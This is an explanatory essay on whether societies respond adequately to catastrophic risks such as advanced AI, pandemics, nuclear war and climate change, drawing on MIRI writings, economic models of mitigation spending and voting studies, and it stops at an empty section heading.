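# Societal sanity: whether civilisation deals with catastrophic risks by default

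## What it means for a risk to be solved by default

Societal sanity is an informal name for how far a society's collective decisions follow the evidence about threats and respond in proportion to them. The term is used in an argument about catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Some catastrophic risks are also existential risks, which could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definitions appear in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes alongside extinction.

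A catastrophic risk is solved by default if the default response alone prevents the catastrophe. The default response is whatever institutions would do about the risk without extra effort from people who target it in particular. Targeted effort is the work those people add beyond what ordinary incentives would produce. Almost everyone expects governments, companies and scientists to do something about catastrophic risks by default. Regulators write rules, firms fear lawsuits, researchers like important problems, and politicians want to protect their own lives. But people who agree on most of the facts about a risk can still disagree sharply about whether the default response will be enough, and the answer affects how much targeted effort the risk deserves.

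### The question and the argument for hope

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser asked whether elite decision-makers would cope with human-level AI, and whatever comes after it, without the special efforts that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. Muehlhauser then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. Bostrom, a philosopher, and Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had argued that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Muehlhauser had several reasons to worry. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had once believed that AI was close had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive too suddenly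 for anyone to prepare.

He then set out the opposing argument, which he did not himself endorse. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, but warned that Shulman might not endorse the details. According to the argument, signs of dangerous AI will probably be visible before it arrives, because conceptual insights often take years of incremental tweaking and because performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. Once elites see the signs, they are likely to take safety measures. They took effective measures against asteroids, they devote large resources to climate change, and self-interest may favour action on AI in a way that it does not on climate. These measures will be good enough, partly because leaders can find the best expert opinion with simple rules of thumb such as looking for Nobel prizes. In addition, the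 easiest AI designs to build may also be easy to adjust, early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser had stronger evidence that visible dangers draw action than that the action will suffice. He could support the first claim with things that elites had already done, but the second rested mostly on guesses about what AI would turn out to be like. Large climate budgets show that people spend money on addressing a danger once they see it, but they are weak evidence that the money will be enough.

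Muehlhauser was not very comforted, for three reasons. Elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would come without visible signals above 10%. And he thought the elites' safety measures would probably be insufficient. In *Elites and AI* (2013), a follow-up in which he collected other people's opinions, his own answer to the question was "probably not".

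### Difficulty and competence

An institution can fail because the problem is hard or because the institution is bad at solving problems. Muehlhauser separated these causes in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). He proposed that an investigator first describe what kind of problem it is to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do the jobs people do, and how hard that problem is. Only then would the investigator consider whether civilisation will be competent to handle that kind of problem when it arrives. Civilisational competence here means the ability of a society's institutions to solve a problem of a given kind and difficulty in the time available.

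In his sketch, the difficulty came mostly from the problem itself rather than from anyone's foolishness. Controlling a system cleverer than its makers raises problems that nobody has solved for any other system. People usually get things right by learning from dozens or hundreds of failures, and AGI might allow only a handful of attempts. Competition between nations or companies could also reward speed over safety. Because problems differ in difficulty, a very sane society could fail at one this hard and a rather foolish society can still get through an easy one.

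As evidence about competence, Muehlhauser described a meeting of people from science, technology, finance and politics. Someone suggested that countries copy practices that work elsewhere, such as opt-out organ donation. Everyone agreed that this was obviously a good idea but impossible, so they moved on. Muehlhauser thought a good outcome from AGI looked much harder to achieve than the things civilisation routinely fails at. In the same MIRI essay, he offered a case that counts against his own view. An observer in 1950 might have predicted that the world lacked the competence to avoid all-out nuclear war for fifty years, but the world did avoid it, "if only barely".

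The nuclear case seems more relevant, because leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war, whereas few officials lose anything when a country keeps its old donor register. Their inaction on the register may show a lack of motive more than a lack of ability, in which case they might still act on a danger that threatened them personally. Still, the nuclear case is a single observation, and luck may have played a large part in avoiding war.

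Muehlhauser stressed that difficulty and competence both have several dimensions. A problem can be technically hard and politically easy, or the reverse. Different parts of a civilisation are good at different things, and some are improving while others are not. Competence can also change in response to the danger. He left open whether a jump in humanity's capabilities, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, brings a matching jump in its ability to control them.

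This makes the historical record awkward to use, as an earlier MIRI project found. Muehlhauser had asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to examine how policy-makers had dealt with past events that resembled the invention of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a past case informative. The threat comes at a somewhat unpredictable time, the world has little experience of it, a good outcome needs difficult global coordination, and preparation takes a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers also have strong personal incentives to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster. The cases MIRI studied had only some of these features. Climate change, for instance, falls hardest on poor people in poor countries, so it gives policy-makers much less personal incentive than AGI would. After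 a few fairly shallow investigations, MIRI drew no confident conclusion about how well policy-makers would handle AGI, but it treated the 2008 crisis as a small reason for concern.

### Default compared with what?

A prediction of what will happen "by default" also needs a baseline, because it excludes some of the effort that people might make, and different speakers exclude different amounts.

On a *no-action* baseline, nobody does anything about the risk. On an *ordinary-motives* baseline, nobody acts out of concern for the long-term future, but people still act to save their own lives, make money, win elections or obey the law. On a *frozen-effort* baseline, everyone who works on the risk today continues, whatever their reasons, but total effort does not grow.

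Whether smallpox would have been solved by default depends on the baseline. On a no-action baseline, institutions would not have ended the disease, which was thousands of years old and, according to figures MIRI gathered, still killed about two million people a year in 1966. On an ordinary-motives baseline, they plausibly would have. Countries already free of smallpox had to keep vaccinating their citizens, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968, so they had a financial reason to support eradication even if they didn't care about the distant future. If the world's effort had stayed at its 1966 level, however, eradication probably would not have happened, since it came only after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967.

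Climate researchers have had the same problem and have not fully solved it. In its glossary, the IPCC (2014), the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, describes baseline scenarios as assuming no policies beyond those already in force, legislated or planned. That is close to frozen effort. Yet the IPCC adds that authors use "baseline scenario" interchangeably with "no policy scenario", which sounds like no action at all. It also says that "business as usual" has fallen out of favour because it is hard to imagine what would count as usual over a century. Grant et al. (2020) likewise complain that much of the literature treats reference scenarios, baselines and counterfactuals as the same thing, although a baseline with no explicit mitigation is only one kind of reference scenario.

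The choice of baseline can change whether a claim such as "warming will stay below 3°C this century by default" is true. The claim roughly holds on a frozen-effort baseline, since warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest figures, as given in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). It probably fails on a no-action baseline, because 2.8°C is only just under the limit and Ord argues in *The Precipice Revisited* that humanity's response to climate change has already pushed emissions below business as usual. The projection also depends on whether the default includes pledges that governments have not yet fulfilled. It drops to 2.6°C if they carry out their climate pledges, and to about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

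A baseline can also make it look as if there has been progress when there has not. In the same UN figures, the gap between countries' pledges and their current policies appeared to narrow. Mail & Guardian explains that this was largely because the analysts dropped the American pledge after the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, and projected the country's emissions from its current policies instead.

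For AI, the baselines differ mostly in how much future growth in effort they include. Sinick, one of the optimists in *Elites and AI*, pointed out that an AI disaster would be a catastrophe for people now alive as well as a threat to the long-term future, so even people who care nothing about the far future would want to prevent it. On this view, ordinary motives could produce much more effort later than they do now. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said in Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", and he did not particularly expect that to change.

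Yudkowsky's remark combines an observation with a forecast, and only the forecast conflicts with the argument for hope. Shulman's argument is that people act after the signals appear, so an optimist would expect roughly as little action as there was in 2013. In his 2014 essay, Muehlhauser counted fewer than five people in the world researching "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for AI that reliably does good, full-time. If effort had stayed at that level, there would have been almost none, so someone could have been pessimistic about what would happen if effort stayed frozen but still quite optimistic about what people would do from ordinary motives.

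The default response, as defined earlier, is closest to the ordinary-motives baseline. They differ because some people target a risk for the sake of those alive today, and their work also counts as targeted effort. Once targeted effort has begun, no one can observe the default response directly. Climate policy has a similar problem with "additionality", the requirement that a funded project go beyond what would have happened anyway. According to the IPCC glossary, additionality is difficult to establish because the baseline is counterfactual.

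Estimates of total risk depend on the same choice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. That estimate already allows for substantial growth in humanity's efforts to reduce the risk. He thought the risk would be about twice as high if concern and resources stayed at their current levels.

### The argument as a calculation

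The argument for hope has the form of a chain, so one can put numbers on it. Suppose that the problem is real, in the sense that it will end in catastrophe unless people act. Then:

P(handled, if real) = P(seen in time) × P(action if seen) × P(enough if action)

If the three terms were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their product would be 0.315. Institutions would fail about two times in three, even though each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail.

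The numbers are, if anything, higher than Muehlhauser's doubts imply. A chance above 10% that AI arrives without visible signals puts the first term below 0.9, and "likely insufficient" puts the last below 0.5. But the formula leaves out good luck and any preparation people make before the danger becomes visible, which includes some targeted effort.

So far the calculation has assumed that the problem is real. Suppose instead that it has only a 0.3 chance of being real, and that nothing terrible happens if it is not. The overall chance of avoiding this catastrophe is then:

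0.7 + 0.3 × 0.315 ≈ 0.79

Someone can therefore believe that institutions would probably fail the test and that things will probably be fine, because most of the 0.79 comes from worlds where the test never takes place. Even if institutions had no chance of handling a real problem, the probability of a good outcome would only fall to 0.70. If their chance of handling one stayed the same, that probability would drop below one half only if the chance of a real problem rose above about 0.73.

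We can therefore infer very little about a person's view of institutions from their overall optimism. A second person who is 80% sure that the problem is real and gives institutions a 75% chance of handling it has an overall figure of 0.80, almost the same as the first person's 0.79. But they disagree about both the danger and the institutions, so they would react differently to news. Proof that the danger was real would cut the first person's figure to 0.32 and the second person's only to 0.75. The same ambiguity applies to the researchers who argued in interviews in 2019 that AI would probably be safe by default, since a person can hold that view because the technical problem looks easy or because they trust people to solve it.

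Ord draws a matching distinction for climate change. People reduced the risk by lowering emissions. Separately, scientists revised their estimate of how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the IPCC has since narrowed that range to 2.5°C to 4°C. The new evidence made extreme warming look less likely, but the climate was no safer as a result, so only the fall in emissions counts in favour of societal sanity.

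A probability of 0.79 still leaves about a 0.21 chance of catastrophe from a single source, which is higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

### Why the three factors may move together

The formula is correct as long as each term is conditional on the ones before it. The usual mistake is to estimate the terms separately, perhaps from different historical cases, and multiply them as if they were independent. They probably aren't, because the same facts about a danger affect whether people notice it, whether they act and whether the action works.

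The most obvious of these facts is how fast the danger develops. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, expected that before people face any given control problem, they will have faced slightly easier ones with only slightly lower stakes. If he is right, people will be able to see the danger easily, and they will have time to act and practice with similar problems. They will have none of these advantages if AI arrives abruptly.

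Suppose, again only for illustration, that gradual and abrupt development are equally likely. In the gradual case the three terms are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, so institutions handle the problem with probability 0.72. In the abrupt case they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives 0.08. The averages of the terms are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, as before, and their product is still 0.32. But the true chance of success is the average of 0.72 and 0.08, which is 0.40. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the chance of success. It also hides the more useful fact that this chance depends mostly on whether development is gradual or abrupt.

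Bad habits of mind can also link the factors. Sinick, who read about the 2008 crisis for MIRI, found that several key figures seemed overconfident and neglected unlikely but severe outcomes. They ignored Brooksley Born, who had headed the American regulator for futures markets, when she warned about excessive borrowing. Sinick also suspected that officials left some risks alone because no existing agency was responsible for them. Overconfident people like these will be slow to see a danger, and when they do act, they will probably prepare for too mild a version of it. So if an institution ignores early warnings, that is some evidence that its eventual response will be poor.

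The links can also run the other way. Wei Dai, a cryptographer quoted in *Elites and AI*, imagined steady progress in AI with apparent progress in controlling it, followed by a "last-minute scramble" by elites that would probably come too late. In his scenario, action becomes likely only once the danger is unmistakable, and by then it has little chance of working. A forecaster's estimates also depend on what counts as seeing the danger. If a few worried experts are enough, P(seen in time) is high and P(action if seen) is low. If it takes a widely reported disaster, action is nearly certain, but there may no longer be time for it to work.

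## Who has reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe

People who see a danger in time may still leave others to pay for preventing it. Whether institutions prevent catastrophes by default therefore depends partly on who pays and who benefits. With catastrophic risks, most of the benefit of prevention goes to people who don't pay for it.

### Why prevention gets too little money

The economist Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, set out the problem formally in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction. Let M stand for mitigation, meaning effort that lowers the risk. One more unit of M has a marginal social benefit (MSB), which is its worth to everyone, and a marginal private benefit (MPB), which is its worth to whoever pays for it. Leigh's claim is that:

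MSB(M) > MPB(M)

People pay for more prevention only while it is worth the price to them individually. They therefore stop when more prevention would still be worth the price to everyone combined.

Part of the gap exists because human survival is a global public good, a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it helped to pay. If one government pays for safer laboratories, the risk of an engineered pandemic falls everywhere, but only that government's taxpayers bear the cost. Suppose a programme costs $30 billion and is worth $10 billion to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $100 billion, but none would buy the programme alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay for it.

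The gap is wider once future people are counted, because they will bear the consequences of today's risks but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Their interests count only as far as people now alive choose to care about them. Economists often discount the future, which can shrink even that concern to almost nothing. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. At 3%, it is worth about 2.6 million. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of technical research on extinction risk from AI, adds that risk assessments rarely put any value on the existence of future generations.

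How much this matters depends on one's ethics. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. For someone who holds the second view, this part of the gap disappears. The problem of borders remains on either view, because it concerns people alive now.

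Prevention is also politically difficult because taxpayers and regulated companies bear the costs immediately, while the benefits come later, if at all, and consist of disasters that do not happen. A government that tightens access to the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens may prevent a disaster without being able to show that it did.

The last part of Leigh's argument concerns which technologies people build. He makes the probability of extinction, p, depend on the stock of potentially dangerous capability, A, and the stock of defensive capacity, D. The risk rises with A and falls with D, so mitigation can work in two ways:

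dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first term is the effect of holding back dangerous capability (A), and the second is the effect of building up defence (D). In biology, A includes cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, while D includes rapid diagnostic tests, wastewater monitoring and quickly adaptable vaccines. A company that makes DNA synthesis cheaper keeps much of the revenue, whereas a city that detects a new virus in its sewage protects millions of people elsewhere who paid nothing. Private investment therefore tends to increase A faster than D, and the risk can rise even though nobody wants it to.

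In practice the division is less clear. Companies sell vaccines and security software at a profit because the buyer gets much of the protection, and Leigh notes that faster DNA synthesis helps medical researchers as well as attackers. His argument is strongest for defences that mainly protect people other than the buyer, and gives much less reason to expect a shortage of other defences.

### Hockey helmets and arms races

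Competition can make prevention harder still. Muehlhauser's 2014 essay for MIRI quotes the economist Robert Frank on an observation by Thomas Schelling. Hockey players left to themselves almost never wore helmets, though almost all of them would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Playing without a helmet made injury more likely but slightly improved a player's chance of winning, perhaps because he could see and hear better.

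Some illustrative numbers show why the players could not solve this alone. Suppose that playing bareheaded against an opponent in a helmet is worth 3 points to the bareheaded player and costs the opponent 3 points. Suppose also that going without a helmet costs a player 2 points in extra risk of injury. One player's results are then:

| | Opponent wears a helmet | Opponent plays bareheaded |
|---|---|---|
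| Player wears a helmet | 0 | −3 |
| Player plays bareheaded | 1 | −2 |

Each player is one point better off without a helmet, whatever the opponent does. Both therefore go without helmets and end up at −2, when they could have had 0 by wearing them. Neither gains an advantage, and both are more likely to get hurt.

Frank calls this a positional externality, because each person's result depends on how they stand relative to others. Arms races work the same way. A country buys missiles to be stronger than its rival, the rival does the same, and the balance returns to where it was, but both have spent the money and now face more missiles. AI developers who race each other have a similar problem.

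Positional problems differ from ordinary free-riding in what happens to someone who acts alone. A country that pays for disease surveillance by itself gets poor value for its money, but it is still safer than before. A country that disarms by itself may end up worse off than if it had done nothing, like the only hockey player wearing a helmet. Goodwill therefore helps less in an arms race. But a binding rule can require little sacrifice, because once a league requires helmets, no player loses an edge by wearing one. Countries have no higher authority to impose such a rule, so they have to negotiate it themselves and check that their rivals keep it.

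The race can also end without a rule if the danger is large enough. If the risk of injury subtracted 4 points instead of 2, the player would do better wearing a helmet whatever the opponent did. But this only works if the players know how large the danger is and if the person who takes the risk is the one in danger. In a race to build a dangerous technology, much of the danger falls on bystanders.

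### What survival is worth to people alive today

Sinick argues, however, that even selfish people would want to prevent a disaster that threatened their own lives. Economists have tried to estimate how much such people should be willing to pay.

To estimate what preventing a catastrophe is worth, economists usually start from the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much more pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. American government agencies use values of around $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

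The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1% chance of death should be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to an average American. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the person has perhaps forty years of life left to lose. Jones suggests that this could justify paying 5–10% of income a year over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives. These figures assume that the money would remove the whole risk for certain, which nobody is offering to do.

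Jones therefore built a model in which the money removes only part of the risk. One representative person divides income between consumption and safety. If each of N people spends x on safety, the risk of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person keeps spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good in consumption.

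In the main case, the risk without any spending (δ₀) is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger comes once, after ten years, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations. Jones calculated that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share falls to 5.9%. If people give modest weight to one future generation as large as the present one, it rises to 29.5%.

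Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the simulations it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was very low or the money did little to reduce it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones and others for not considering that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals might have reasons to leave people unharmed, which would lower the risk.

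The large percentages deserve some suspicion. Jones estimates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 draft appears to compare the benefit over a whole remaining lifetime with the cost of one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years are counted, the benefit in the main case no longer justifies the expense. Spending a full year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000 and cut the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at $10 million per life.

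Jones's basic idea still holds after this correction, but it depends much more on how much risk reduction the money buys. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, and ignoring discounting, the spending would be worthwhile if it cut each person's chance of death by about 0.085 percentage points. Whether it would reduce the risk from AI that much depends on technology and politics, and can't be worked out from the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) doesn't settle this either. It estimates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a low risk of AI catastrophe, but it assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome.

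### A cheaper package

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, makes a more modest case for the same conclusion. Shulman's ideas were behind the argument for hope that Muehlhauser described. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they mostly rely on Ord's estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Together, these risks imply about a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

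Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States, including vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would cost about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion. More than 90% of the money would go towards biological threats, and at most $10 billion would go towards AI safety and governance.

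They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For a population of 330 million, with a low value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7% over ten years, the benefit is:

0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package is therefore worth more than it costs, even when only the benefits to Americans are counted. This result also depends very little on future generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would be lived by people already alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is about $517 billion.

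The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is an educated guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other cautious assumptions, the costs would exceed the benefits if the package reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

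Their argument about pandemics is stronger because it doesn't rely on an estimate of an unprecedented event. According to one estimate they cite, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the annual risk is about 1%, and cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

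### Why nobody may buy a good bargain

If the estimates of risk and effectiveness are roughly right, these calculations show that selfish people have a reason to want prevention, but not that anyone has a selfish reason to supply it. Jones's model uses one representative person for everybody, and Shulman and Thornley add up the benefits to all Americans. Both methods assume that people can act together, which is difficult according to the public-goods argument.

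The package would cost about $1,200 per American and give each of them protection worth about $1,960, which is a good bargain if everyone pays. But a single citizen who sent in $1,200 would buy only one 330-millionth of that protection, if the effect is proportional to the money, and this would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent to them. As Shulman and Thornley note, few of the many people who would benefit from a safer world have a selfish reason to work for one. A selfish and well-informed person could therefore hope that the government adopts the package and still do nothing to bring it about.

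A president, by contrast, could put the whole package into effect with one decision, but doing so would lower the president's own risk of death by only about 0.055 percentage points. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth about $3,850 to the president before discounting, and few politicians would risk an election for that amount.

The same reasoning helps to explain why leaders may take more care in a nuclear crisis, when a single order could greatly change their chance of being alive a week later. Self-preservation is a strong motive in that situation, but a weak one for supporting a long programme that makes everyone slightly safer.

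Governments' actions soon after COVID-19 support this reading. According to Shulman and Thornley, an early version of President Biden's main spending bill included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but the final version, the Inflation Reduction Act, included none. The pandemic may have cost the country thousands of times as much.

Voters might give politicians a reason to prevent disasters by rewarding those who do. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such a reward in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they collected election results, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending over the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They then tested whether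 the president's party did better in a county when that county had received more money. Because they compared each county with itself over time, its lasting party loyalties cannot explain the results. They also adjusted for national swings and the damage each county had suffered.

Voters significantly rewarded spending on relief but did not reward spending on preparedness. An Econlib comment on an early draft described the relationship between relief spending and the governing party's vote as "sharply positive". Healy and Malhotra repeated the analysis leaving out one election at a time. Their five estimates of the effect of preparedness on the party's vote share ranged from −0.189 to 0.007 for each near-tripling of spending per person. Four were negative, but the standard errors were about 0.1, so none was clearly different from zero.

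Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

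Healy and Malhotra suggest several explanations. Relief mostly goes to individuals as direct payments, whereas a flood barrier is a public good. Voters cannot see the damage a barrier prevented, and the flood may come after the president who paid for it has left office. The study does not establish which explanation matters most.

These results are discouraging because natural disasters should be an easy case. They happen often, most of the benefit of a flood barrier stays near the barrier, and much of it arrives within a few years, so free-riding between countries and neglect of future generations can hardly explain why voters ignored the spending. Still, governments don't act only for votes. Presidents spent $195 million a year on preparedness without any visible electoral reward, and after the attacks of September 2001 the government spent far more on equipping firefighters, mainly with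 terrorism in mind.

### Dangers that nobody has lived through

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare catastrophes are a distinct kind of problem because, unlike floods, they give voters no experience to learn from. In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to take too much of it. Societies can overcome such tragedies if experience teaches them to act together, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture Wiener gave for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For example, a village can see its catch shrink and agree on limits. People have no such experience to guide them when a risk has never happened and might leave nobody to learn from it.

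Wiener names three reasons why such risks get too little attention. The first is what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so an event without examples seems unlikely. The second is mass numbing, which means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths may hardly trouble them more than a million. The third is underdeterrence, a failure of law. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if someone could collect the damages, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company to pay and no court to order payment.

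Wiener's unavailability heuristic fills a gap in Leigh's argument. Leigh observes that the annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and that insurers can price this risk because they have long records. Nobody has such records for extinction, so policymakers' estimates may be too low. Poor data alone could equally make the estimates too high, but the heuristic gives a reason to expect that most are too low.

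Wiener also argues that, contrary to a common belief, experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public often worries more about familiar dangers, especially after a vivid accident. If he is right, politicians who faithfully follow public opinion will do too little about rare catastrophes. In *Climate policy*, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2011) similarly complain that elected officials both cater to voters' mistaken beliefs about climate change and encourage them.

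Greater worry among experts does not prove that they are right, since people may choose to study a risk because it already worries them. Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for acting early, better than uncertainty alone. But he does not recommend precaution regardless of its consequences, and warns that a measure against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

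### When self-interest is enough

Countries do sometimes overcome these obstacles, including free-riding. In 2013 the economist Gary Libecap investigated why some global externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a decision) receive an effective response and others do not. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI lists this work as an example of how to study civilisational competence.

A country has reason to pay the whole cost of prevention if its own citizens gain more than that cost. The United States could justify Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package by the benefits to Americans alone. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, then on their cautious figures it would be worth buying only for a group of countries that shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley say the same of replacing fossil fuels. A fall in the price of prevention can therefore turn a problem that needs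 a treaty into one that a single rich country has reason to solve. The United States had a similar reason to pay for eradicating smallpox, because it would no longer have to spend money every year on vaccinating Americans.

Self-interest also works much better when the person who pays for protection is the one who receives it. According to Jones, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3% from COVID-19, largely by limiting their own activity. Staying at home made a person safer immediately, whatever other people did. Leigh points out that before the pandemic, the same population had paid for too few masks and tests. People seem willing to pay a great deal for their own safety, but this did little for prevention in advance, when each person's contribution would mostly have protected others.

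Restraint must also not give a rival an advantage, unless some rule binds the rival too. Leaders must also believe that the danger is large and that it can be reduced. In Jones's model, spending nothing is best if the risk without any effort is 0.1% instead of 1%. Two selfish leaders with the same values could therefore choose opposite policies because they trust different experts. If either could cause the catastrophe alone, the less worried leader's choice matters more. Shulman and Thornley note that the actors who most underestimate a technology's dangers are the most likely to deploy it.

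Searching for dangerous asteroids meets most of these conditions. One country can afford the search and does not fall behind its rivals by doing it. Slowing down a profitable technology with military uses meets hardly any of the conditions, because other people get most of the safety and the country that slows down may lose money and power.

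## When obvious remedies go unused, and whether an outsider can tell

Optimists about the default response reason that if there were a cheap way to make a catastrophe much less likely, surely some official, scientist or donor would already have found it and paid for it. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tried to work out when that inference is sound. Most of his examples come from medicine, finance and academic research, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophic risks.

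### Shares, houses and cheap ways to save lives

Yudkowsky starts from the economists' idea of an efficient market. A price is efficient, relative to a particular person, if that person cannot predict its average change. They may still expect it to move. If a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put, its expected change is:

0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0

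The prices of widely traded shares come close to this, because thousands of skilled people look for errors and anyone who finds one can profit from it. They can buy a share that is too cheap, or short-sell one that is too expensive by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later for less. Either trade pushes the price towards its proper level. An amateur who thinks that Microsoft shares are obviously mispriced should therefore suspect their own reasoning first.

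A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from knowing better, even though its prices may be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a town where 10,000 houses are for sale and 20,000 foolish buyers believe that prices can only rise. 10,000 shrewd investors expect prices to fall, but they can only stay away because nobody can short-sell a house. The foolish buyers bid against each other until half of them give up, and the rest pay too much. An underpriced house would soon rise in price, because any of the investors could buy it. An outsider can therefore believe that the town's houses are overpriced without explaining why no professional has profited from the error.

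Adequacy extends the idea to goods other than money. A field is adequate at a given price if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do good at that price. In Yudkowsky's example the price is $100,000 for 10,000 lives, or $10 a life. If a well-known measure would save lives that cheaply and nobody has paid for it, the health system is inadequate at that price. The same system could be adequate at $10 a life and inadequate at $1,000, so calling an institution inadequate means little without a price.

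With catastrophic risks, adequacy matters most. If Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimates are right, their $400 billion package would save about 180,000 American lives on average, at about $2.2 million each. American agencies routinely pay several times as much per life. In these terms, they are claiming that the United States is inadequate at saving lives for $2.2 million each. Nobody can make money by spotting this opportunity, so it can remain open for years.

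### How a valuable project stays undone

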